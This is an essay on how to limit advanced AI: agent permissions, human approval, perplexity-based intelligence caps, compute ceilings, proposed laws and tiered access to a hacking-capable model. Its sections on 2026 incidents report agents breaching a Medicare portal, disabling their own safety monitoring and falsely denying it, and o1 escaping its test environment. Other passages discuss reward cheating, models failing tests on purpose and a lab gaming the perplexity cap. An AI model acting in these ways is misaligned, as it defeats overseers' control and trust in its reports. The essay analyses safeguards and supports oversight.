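Scientist AI is also still mostly a plan. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guard for other companies' models. The 2026 paper specifies what the relabelling of the training data must achieve but does not give a finished method. Money is less of an obstacle than it was, since LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million.

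A simpler guard could be built sooner. The 2025 plan was to start by retraining an existing language model to estimate risks. But such a model would already have learned to imitate people, so the argument that it has no goals would not apply.

### Whether tools lose to agents

A tool AI only supplies information, and people approve and carry out every action. The writer Gwern Branwen gave the best-known argument against relying on tool AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argues that they will lose the market to agents, partly because a tool has to wait for a person, who has to be paid.

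Gwern also claims that agents are better at the intellectual work itself, because learning and answering involve many choices. If a doctor asks about a rare disease, a pure tool answers from what it learned in training, while an agent can look up recent cases, notice that two conflict, run a calculation and decide to keep looking. During training, an agent can also pick the examples it can learn most from. If Gwern is right, a ban on agents would give up some of the intelligence that made the tool attractive.

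There are also reasons to expect tools to turn into agents. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources its owner has. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more capable than any of the others, so the best plan may be to let it act. People also try to make tools autonomous without the tool suggesting it. In 2020, within weeks of OpenAI giving outside programmers access to a text-predicting model, someone connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous.

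Much of the commercial prediction had come true by 2026. Companies released agents much faster from 2025 onwards and gave them more autonomy. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and its derivatives grew faster than any earlier open-source projects. *Aren't AIs just tools?* explains that AI companies make their models more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense.

Doubts about agents' reliability and security have become one of the main obstacles to adoption. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's own agents completed without human help fewer than half of the research tasks lasting two to four hours. For work like this, an agent that asks for help may be more useful than one that never does.

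The claim about intelligence has partly held up. Most of a language model's knowledge still comes from pretraining on a fixed body of text, during which it takes no actions. This suggests that a large, passive predictor can do much of an agent's intellectual work. But reinforcement learning has added a great deal, probably including most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement at hacking. The best models also choose how long to reason and what to look up, much as Gwern expected.

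Most of these choices don't require power over the outside world. A model can run a program in a sealed test environment or search a stored copy of the medical literature without being able to spend money or change anyone's records. Gwern's argument is therefore a serious problem for Scientist AI, which would give up training by reward, but a much smaller one for limits on permissions. A developer can train a system as an agent and still restrict what it may do once people use it.

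The restriction then has to hold against a system that may try to get around it. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. It predicts that models will become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.

### Many bounded services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) suggested a way to get the benefits of a very capable AI without building a single agent that does everything. Drexler pointed out that real AI systems come out of research and development and provide services by performing tasks. Enough of these services together could eventually automate almost anything people do. Earlier studies of superintelligence had usually imagined one mind pursuing one goal.

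Lee (2021) explains in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* that each service would deliver a limited result with limited resources and time. It could still be superhuman at its own task. To develop a drug, a company might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict whether they are toxic and a third to schedule laboratory tests. Each would stop after delivering its result, and people would choose which drug to pursue. No service would need access to the whole project or the company's bank account.

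It is hard to decide how to divide the work. When a test fails, someone has to decide whether to change the molecule, repeat the test or abandon the project. People making these decisions become the bottleneck in a large project, but an AI making them needs an overall goal and the authority to start other services, which makes it look much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. There is also a strong commercial temptation to build such an agent, because some customers will want to tell a single system to make money and leave the rest to it, even though services can do the productive work of an economy.

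Services can also fail together even if each one is safe. A wrong toxicity estimate may pass through every later stage, because each service treats the previous result as correct. Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow AIs could even collude.

Today's agents follow part of Drexler's design. A company can give the same general model many separate, short jobs, with different permissions for each. This keeps the design's limits on resources and time, but the model is not specialised, so safety depends mostly on the permissions. The user gains some flexibility, since the model can handle unexpected requests that no specialised service covers.

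### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues set the limit at a higher level of autonomy, ruling out systems that can write and run their own code beyond preset constraints. They reviewed recent agent products and research and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up more control. They think semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit, depending on how complex the task is and how people are involved.

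Their position sacrifices much less usefulness than a ban on agents would. An agent that writes and tests code overnight in a sealed environment stays within limits set in advance, so it would remain legal under a law that used their definition. But the protection such a law offered would depend on how strict those limits were. A developer could give an agent a long list of permissions, including payments and access to other companies' computers, and call the list a constraint.

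More autonomy generally means more risk, but there are exceptions, such as Aguirre's self-driving car. Trading programs, similarly, act faster than any person could approve, but only within tight limits on what they may do. A developer can therefore sometimes let an agent act without approval by narrowing the actions it can take.

### What agents did in 2026

Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In the best-known incident, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

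Narrower permissions would probably have prevented the breach if the agent's task had nothing to do with Medicare. The operator could have limited the agent to a list of websites that left out the portal. If the task did require the portal, the operator could only have restricted the agent's account there, and a flaw in the portal might have let the agent past that restriction.

The case for limits is clearer with the agents that attacked real organisations during AISI's cybersecurity tests. A sealed network with imitation targets would have kept them from reaching those organisations, though building realistic targets takes time and money.

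*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two later cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it. These cases show that telling an agent what it may do is less reliable than making other actions impossible, because the agent can misread an instruction or stretch its meaning. If its account has no access to the monitoring system, it can't weaken the monitoring even when it misreads an instruction. Restricting access would not have prevented the false denial, but a log that the agent can't edit would expose it.

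None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and the published cases don't show how often agents misbehave. Companies may not notice or report every case. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) describes an open letter from October calling for AI breaches to be made public. Without such reports, it is hard to know which permissions cause the most trouble.

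### Least privilege in practice

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its work requires. For AI agents, access should also change with the task. An agent answering a customer's email may need to read one order, but it doesn't need every customer's address. It needs permission to issue a refund only if the customer is owed one.

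Governments and companies largely agree that agents' access should be limited. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks developers to give each agent only the tools it needs, a principle called least privilege. China's industry ministry advises organisations not to let agents use administrator privileges. Both are recommendations, not yet enforceable law.

For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex by default has no network access and can edit only the files in its current workspace. Anthropic argues that an agent needs both restrictions. An agent with network access but no limits on files could send a company's secrets to a stranger. An agent that can edit system files might be able to turn the network back on.

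These defaults make the agent somewhat less useful. A programmer whose code depends on a library from the internet has to install it beforehand or allow the agent to download it. Approving each exception takes a little time, so users are tempted to allow everything at once. Huawei Cloud warns against this in its advice on OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer with the user's permissions. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore gains control of the whole machine.

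Least privilege, like any limit the operator sets, works reliably for a careful company but does little to stop someone who wants the agent to cause harm.

### Approval and its cost

Some tasks require actions that are too dangerous to leave to the agent. Singapore's guidance recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user chooses to restrict. For instance, an agent would need approval to delete the only copy of a database but not to edit a draft.

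OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked the user to confirm actions with real consequences, such as a purchase. It required the user to watch on sensitive sites, including email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's system for building agents also lets a person take over and change a proposed action, which is useful when the agent has chosen the right supplier but the wrong quantity.

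The delay depends mostly on how many actions need approval. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take more than eight hours for every hour of the agent's work. If only one action in 100 needs approval, checking takes five minutes. The agent may also have to wait for the person to become available, so a request at two in the morning can stop the work until nine.

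People who receive too many requests also get used to confirming them and begin to approve them without reading. Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both describe this approval fatigue as a central weakness. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it, either by flooding reviewers with requests or by making a harmful action look harmless in its summary.

Asking a person to approve more actions can therefore make an agent less safe. Suppose the agent asks only about a short list of risky actions, which includes 80% of the harmful ones, and a reviewer who sees few requests catches 90% of those. The reviewer stops 72% of all harmful actions. If the agent asks about everything, the reviewer sees every harmful action but may be tired enough to catch only 30% of them. These figures are invented, but they show why Microsoft recommends sending people only the uncertain or high-impact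 actions.

Anthropic's usage data is a little more encouraging. Experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. They seem to supervise the work as a whole instead of checking each step. This saves time, but an interruption may come too late if the harmful action takes only a second.

Operators can let an agent take some actions without approval if those actions can be undone. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that a person can undo the whole group at once. An agent could then reorganise a company's files overnight, and the staff could restore the old arrangement in the morning. But nobody can recall a leaked medical record or a copy of the agent on someone else's server.

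Many companies also plan to relax the approval rules for agents that prove reliable. This is sensible if the main worry is ordinary mistakes, because a long record of good work shows that mistakes are rare. The record is much less reassuring if the agent might have a hidden goal and behave well only until people stop checking. It is therefore a weak reason to stop requiring approval for actions that could lead to an irreversible loss of control, such as the agent copying its own weights to an outside server.

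## Capping the overall level of intelligence

Permissions stop only the actions an operator thought to forbid, and a more intelligent agent will probably find more actions nobody thought of. Data filters have a similar weakness, because developers have to decide before training which subjects are dangerous. A cap on overall intelligence would avoid this guesswork by limiting the general ability that all the dangerous skills come from. Developers would raise the cap as safeguards improve.

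The case for a cap depends on how hard it is to list dangerous skills in advance. Some of them, like hacking, grow out of general skills without any developer aiming for them, so a regulator who tests for a fixed list could easily miss one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, points out in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that an AI doesn't have to surpass people at everything to become very useful or very dangerous, only at enough things. He adds that it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable a model is.

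A cap on overall intelligence would protect against both misuse and loss of control, since both need a fairly intelligent system. But it can only prevent dangers that require more intelligence than it allows. Existing models can already troubleshoot virology experiments and break into computers, and any cap that labs are likely to accept would leave those models in use.

To apply a cap, developers need a number that rises or falls with general ability, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed one.

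### What perplexity measures

A pretrained model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains how to score these guesses. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a token the model thought unlikely has a high surprisal. The pretraining loss, L, is the average surprisal over a text of T tokens:

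L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the one that came second, and so on. Perplexity is e^L. (Greene uses logarithms to base 2, which only changes the unit.)

Suppose a text begins "The doctor prescribed" and continues "a mild sedative", and each of these three words is one token. Two models give them the following probabilities:

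| | "a" | "mild" | "sedative" | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 2.52 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 2.15 |

A perplexity of 2.52 means that model A's uncertainty is, on average, about the same as in a choice between two and a half equally likely tokens. Model B predicts only one of the words better, but this lowers its average loss by about 0.15. Over 1,000 tokens, the same average difference would make the actual text about 10⁶⁵ times more probable under model B than under model A.

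How well a model predicts text can be a measure of its intelligence. Many tokens are easy to guess, but to predict the last line of a proof or the output of a program, a model has to do some of the reasoning. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods developers use mostly draw on the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict well. If he is right, limiting prediction limits the source of the model's other skills.

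### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 (2022). OpenAI measured them on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the perplexities follow from them if the logarithms are natural, as is usual.

| Loss | Perplexity | Model or expected ability |
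|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | "Further transformative capabilities" |

The last row is a forecast. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full a passage in which Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. Pachocki also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well in the same range, and models to get better at recognising tests.

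He therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Better models have a lower loss, so a cap on intelligence is a minimum loss. Labs would commit not to go below it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then agree on the next limit.

Loss suits this milestone well because writing out its reasoning doesn't lower a model's measured loss, so the loss mainly reflects what the model can do without it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki links better pretraining to the growing ability of OpenAI's models to work without written reasoning. A minimum loss would therefore limit the part of a model's ability that supervisors find hardest to follow. This is a stronger argument for using loss than its resemblance to an intelligence test.

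Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a broader version of the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), a short commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that a lab should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes a capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

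Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They do say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They want shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind, as OpenAI says it did when it paused work on its most capable models in September.

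Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards would constrain the labs if someone independent judged the demonstration. But until the labs name a level and a judge, each can decide for itself that it has done enough.

Choosing the level is hard because nobody knows which abilities appear at which loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted where the capabilities would fall on OpenAI's scale. This ignorance is also the reason for wanting a general cap. It supports setting the limit well before the range that worries Pachocki, but it doesn't determine how far before.

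### How quickly labs could reach the limit

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for its released models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The difference matters for anyone trying to negotiate a limit. To get from 0.76, where the mathematical results began, to 0.68, the lower end of Pachocki's range, the loss has to fall by 0.08. At the two rates this takes

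0.08 / 0.022 ≈ 3.6 years, or 0.08 / 0.156 ≈ 0.5 years.

Governments could plausibly write a treaty in three and a half years, but hardly in six months.

The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the blogger gw (2026) suggests a simpler explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. Brockman described the model nicknamed Spud as the product of this work, and it appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. gw's explanation fits the curve well, since *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up, although Pachocki thinks a similar burst of progress could come as early as 2027.

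The bend could also be partly an artefact of the test. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train on more code than earlier ones did, so a test on code makes them look better. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found some evidence against Ord's objection. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and the three sets of results agreed closely. But he did not have access to OpenAI's models.

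### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

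The most important is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared loss with an index that Anthropic uses for overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
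| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is 15.5 points more capable. If labs had agreed on a minimum loss of 0.89, they would have had to give up GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also warns that if labs can't improve pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning instead, and that this "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). This worry is reasonable, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for its reward, as it did in the experiments with MONA. Pachocki describes a related danger in *An Alien Mind*, that a model that starts with well-aligned thoughts can learn to bend them to suit the goal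 when it is under enough pressure to achieve very hard objectives.

Ivanov estimated how much progress a minimum loss would leave untouched. He fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, from its loss and its release date. He corrected the losses for differences in how models divide text into tokens. Among models with the same loss, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over roughly the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was

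6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if leading closed models behave in the same way. He thinks that might even be the right amount. The true effect could well be smaller, because labs that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and talent into everything else.

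These numbers mean that Pachocki's proposal would have to rely heavily on the "other measurements" it mentions alongside perplexity, but they don't refute the proposal.

The acceleration of 2026 appears in OpenAI's losses but not in two capability indexes based on test results. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If this hypothesis is correct, loss and test scores partly measure different abilities, and a limit on either would not stop the other from improving.

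### Gaming the number

A lab could get around the limit by training a good model and making it look worse on the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but can be as capable as any other model. A subtler version would be hard to notice. Suppose some unimportant symbol makes up 1% of the tokens in the test, and the lab trains its model to give that symbol a probability of one in a million. Each occurrence then has a surprisal of 13.8, which raises the average by up to 0.14. A model with a true loss of 0.70 could score about 0.84 and appear safely above a minimum of 0.76.

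Kaplan points out more generally that developers can change the figure by choosing different training material or a different test format. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks it is easy to raise perplexity while hardly hurting the abilities that matter. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial, but considers perplexity harder to game than most of the alternatives. His view is plausible if an outside evaluator runs the test on text the lab has never seen. Each lab currently tests its models on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the labs' curves but not the numbers themselves, as Kaplan acknowledges.

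Even honest labs would get different numbers, because they divide text into tokens differently. Manheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total surprisal of 120. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their losses are

120 / 120 = 1.0 and 120 / 150 = 0.8.

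A minimum of 0.9 would allow one model and forbid the other, although they predict the text equally well. Dividing by the number of letters instead of the number of tokens would fix this. OpenAI employees quickly responded to Manheim's criticism by saying that such an adjustment was not hard. Manheim's complaint is partly that it is unfair for Anthropic to have to explain why a rule its rival proposed needs correcting.

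Kaplan would combine several measures, which oaoage lists as overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants independent evaluators inside the labs. The ability to evade monitoring is the most attractive of these to limit because customers have little use for it. A limit on overall capability would affect everything customers pay for. A limit on how much AI speeds up AI research would delay the next model but leave the current one just as good at chemistry.

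However, these measures depend on tests, and METR's Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow. A model that recognises a test of its ability to evade monitoring might also deliberately fail it. Loss is harder for the model to fake, because OpenAI measures it before reinforcement learning and on ordinary code. The main risk is that a dishonest developer misreports it, which an auditor might catch.

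### Ceilings on training compute

Many earlier proposals would cap the computation that goes into a model instead of the ability that comes out. A regulator can estimate this before training starts. The number of basic arithmetic operations is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

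Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. The model in the example could use 16 times as many operations in training and still be legal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, drafted a treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The same model would exceed that limit sixtyfold.

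MIRI's draft also addresses two weaknesses of a simpler cap. It sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of an existing model, which would cover the reinforcement learning that a minimum loss does not limit. It would also restrict research into more efficient training methods. Without a restriction of this kind, a fixed ceiling allows more capable models every year. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, after two years a lab could achieve with 10²⁷ operations what had taken 9 × 10²⁷.

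The main advantage of perplexity is that it reflects improvements from both more computers and better methods. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers it much better than compute alone, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps. He argues that if labs limit only the models they train, they will keep discovering better methods, which they can use all at once when the limit ends, as can a rival that steals them.

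Both arguments seem right, but they concern different dangers. A limit on loss gives a better guarantee about the models that exist today, as long as labs measure loss honestly. A limit on a lab's total computing power does more to slow the research behind future models, because experiments need it too. A limit on each training run doesn't have this effect, since a lab can run thousands of small experiments that stay under it.

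### Forbidden traits and limits on pace

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, instead of setting a numerical limit. It would also pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it.

A list is easier to understand than a loss of 0.70, and voters can argue about whether a trait belongs on it. But legislators have to identify the dangerous traits in advance, which a general cap is supposed to make unnecessary. They may also choose traits that existing products have. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. That month Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Kaplan also opposes such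 self-improvement, but only where people don't oversee it.

A limit on pace would let AI become more capable, but only gradually. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft before Congress in December 2026, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer. Two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

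If a law allowed the loss to fall by at most 0.04 a year, labs would need two years to get from 0.76 to 0.68, instead of half a year at the recent rate. Safety researchers would gain a year and a half to improve their monitoring. But the labs could go ahead even if the researchers failed to improve it, whereas Pachocki's limit would hold until someone met the milestone. A limit on pace is therefore most useful when safeguards are improving steadily and mainly need time.

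Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The loss has recently fallen by 0.156 a year. This rate may not last, but if it did, the loss would fall by 0.23 before then, as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for labs to coordinate on the pace of development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that the public should track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Unlike a curve of falling losses, these measures could show whether people were losing control of the process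 that produces the next model, though they can't predict how intelligent that model will be.

### What science and medicine would forgo

None of these proposals requires switching off the models that doctors and scientists already use. Under a minimum loss of 0.70, for instance, a hospital could keep its present assistant for reading patient records, but it would miss any improvement that the next model might have brought.

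OpenAI's curve gives some idea of how much that could be. If labs had agreed at the start of 2026 not to go below a loss of 0.80, they would have had to forgo the model at 0.76. They would also have missed its results in mathematics, unless more reinforcement learning could have produced the same results. A limit just above 0.70 would keep those results but rule out later models with a lower loss. Pachocki hopes that future AI will develop new therapies, and Altman and Brockman say that AI is already helping to find treatments for diseases. Nobody can say which of those treatments would need a model below 0.70, because nobody knows what such a model will be able to do.

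Requiring a minimum loss would put almost no restriction on specialised scientific models. A model that learns from protein sequences doesn't predict English or computer code, so its score on OpenAI's test would be meaningless. This is good for drug research, but it means other limits would have to address biological misuse.

Compute ceilings do affect specialised models. The largest version of Evo 2, the genetic model whose developers left out viruses that infect people, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about twice what MIRI's draft allows but far below Aguirre's ceiling. The draft lets officials make exceptions for fields such as medical technology. Biologists would then depend on those officials to judge whether a model that designs useful genomes could also design harmful ones.

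The effect of banning certain AI traits depends on which traits are banned. Under a ban on recursive self-improvement, a chemist could still use AI to search for antibiotics, but a lab could not let AI develop a better model for that search without human involvement. A broad ban on precursor traits might also take away the tools the chemist already uses.

A limit on pace delays discoveries without permanently preventing any. If a treatment depended on a model with a loss of 0.68, the limit of 0.04 a year would delay it by a year and a half compared with the recent rate. Manheim would go much further than any of the bills' limits on pace by stopping all training until developers agreed on rules. This would delay every such discovery for as long as the negotiations lasted.

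Some medical research also protects people against dangers from AI. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that they are needed to defend against other AI, and he lists engineered pathogens among the dangers. A cap that every developer obeyed would limit both attackers and defenders. If one developer ignored it, researchers designing a vaccine could have a weaker model than the people who made the virus.

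## The case for keeping capabilities and relying on motives and access

Limits on an AI's capabilities weaken defenders as well as attackers, and a careless rival may ignore them. Some people would therefore keep all of the AI's capabilities, train it to have good motives, and let only trusted people use its most dangerous skills.

### Too weak to matter or too strong to be safe

*Superintelligence 13* explains a dilemma Bostrom saw in stunting, which means limiting an AI's capabilities or information. It is hard to make a machine capable enough to be useful but not capable enough to improve itself until nobody can control it. A machine that can invent better learning methods could probably apply them to itself, but one without that ability may be too weak for the problems that made people want a superintelligent machine. Restricting its information may not help much either, because a very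 intelligent machine could infer a lot from very little.

The dilemma is most serious for a cap on overall intelligence, which lowers useful and dangerous skills together. It is much less serious for a limit on a skill the job doesn't require, such as making payments when the job is to summarise invoices.

Limiting one project's machine also leaves other projects free to build a dangerous one. *Superintelligence 13* notes that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, so a less careful project could build an unlimited machine that overtakes the limited one, leaving the careful project with only a weak machine to respond with. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a limited machine might still help people reach a more stable situation.

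The objection is strong for misuse. If one company removes virology from its model and another doesn't, a terrorist can use the second company's model. The objection is weaker for loss of control. Each dangerous agent adds to the risk, so a company that limits its own agents removes its own contribution even if other companies don't limit theirs.

### What defenders did with a stronger model

Computer security offers the clearest evidence that capability can protect people. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic had not released it to the public, but announced that about 50 organisations had access. These organisations maintain software that much of the internet relies on, and they used the model to look for flaws in their own code.

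Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity were found within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions contain different code, but that probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094, or 62.4%, deserved the rating. If the rest are similar, the scan found

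0.624 × 6,202 ≈ 3,900

serious flaws.

But finding a flaw protects no one until someone repairs it. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched only 75 of them. It was still early, since Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, but several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies repaired their own code faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws.

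A model that finds flaws faster than people can fix them is also useful to attackers. The defenders gained an advantage because they had Mythos Preview and the attackers didn't. This example therefore supports keeping a dangerous capability only if the developer can control who uses it.

In biology, a model with full knowledge of viruses might help design a vaccine soon after an outbreak begins. Trials and manufacturing would still take months, so the speedup would probably be smaller than in software.

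Capable models could also help with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that this help is very important because human researchers are too few and too slow. A model too limited to do this research would leave it to human researchers.

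### How tiered access works

Under tiered access, the developer keeps the dangerous skill and decides how much of it each user gets. For most users, safeguards such as classifiers block requests that look like misuse. The developer can remove some of these safeguards for users it has checked, or give a few of them a stronger model. By May 2026 Anthropic had three such arrangements for computer security:

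| Users | What they could use | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | A tool that scans their code with a public model and suggests repairs | An enterprise account |
| Security professionals | Public models without certain safeguards against hacking | A legitimate purpose, such as testing a client's defences |
| Selected organisations | Mythos Preview | Selection by Anthropic |

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, would get Mythos Preview once they met Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

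If Anthropic had removed the hacking skill instead, all these organisations would have lost it, and the model would probably have become worse at helping programmers write code. Tiered access lets the selected organisations use the model's full capabilities. People outside the programme can't use the strongest model, but they benefit when a selected organisation repairs software they rely on.

Most defenders still have no access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the roughly 200 partners are one in a thousand. A small firm that writes its own payment software gets no help from Mythos Preview with that code, so it loses as much usefulness as it would if the capability were removed, at least until a general release.

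Admitting everyone who needs the model would make the restriction much less effective. Suppose one approved organisation in 1,000 is a front for criminals or lets someone steal its login. Among 200 organisations there would probably be none like this, but among 200,000 there would be about 200.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months. The gap raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model that had never learned the relevant science would have lacked that knowledge despite the gap.

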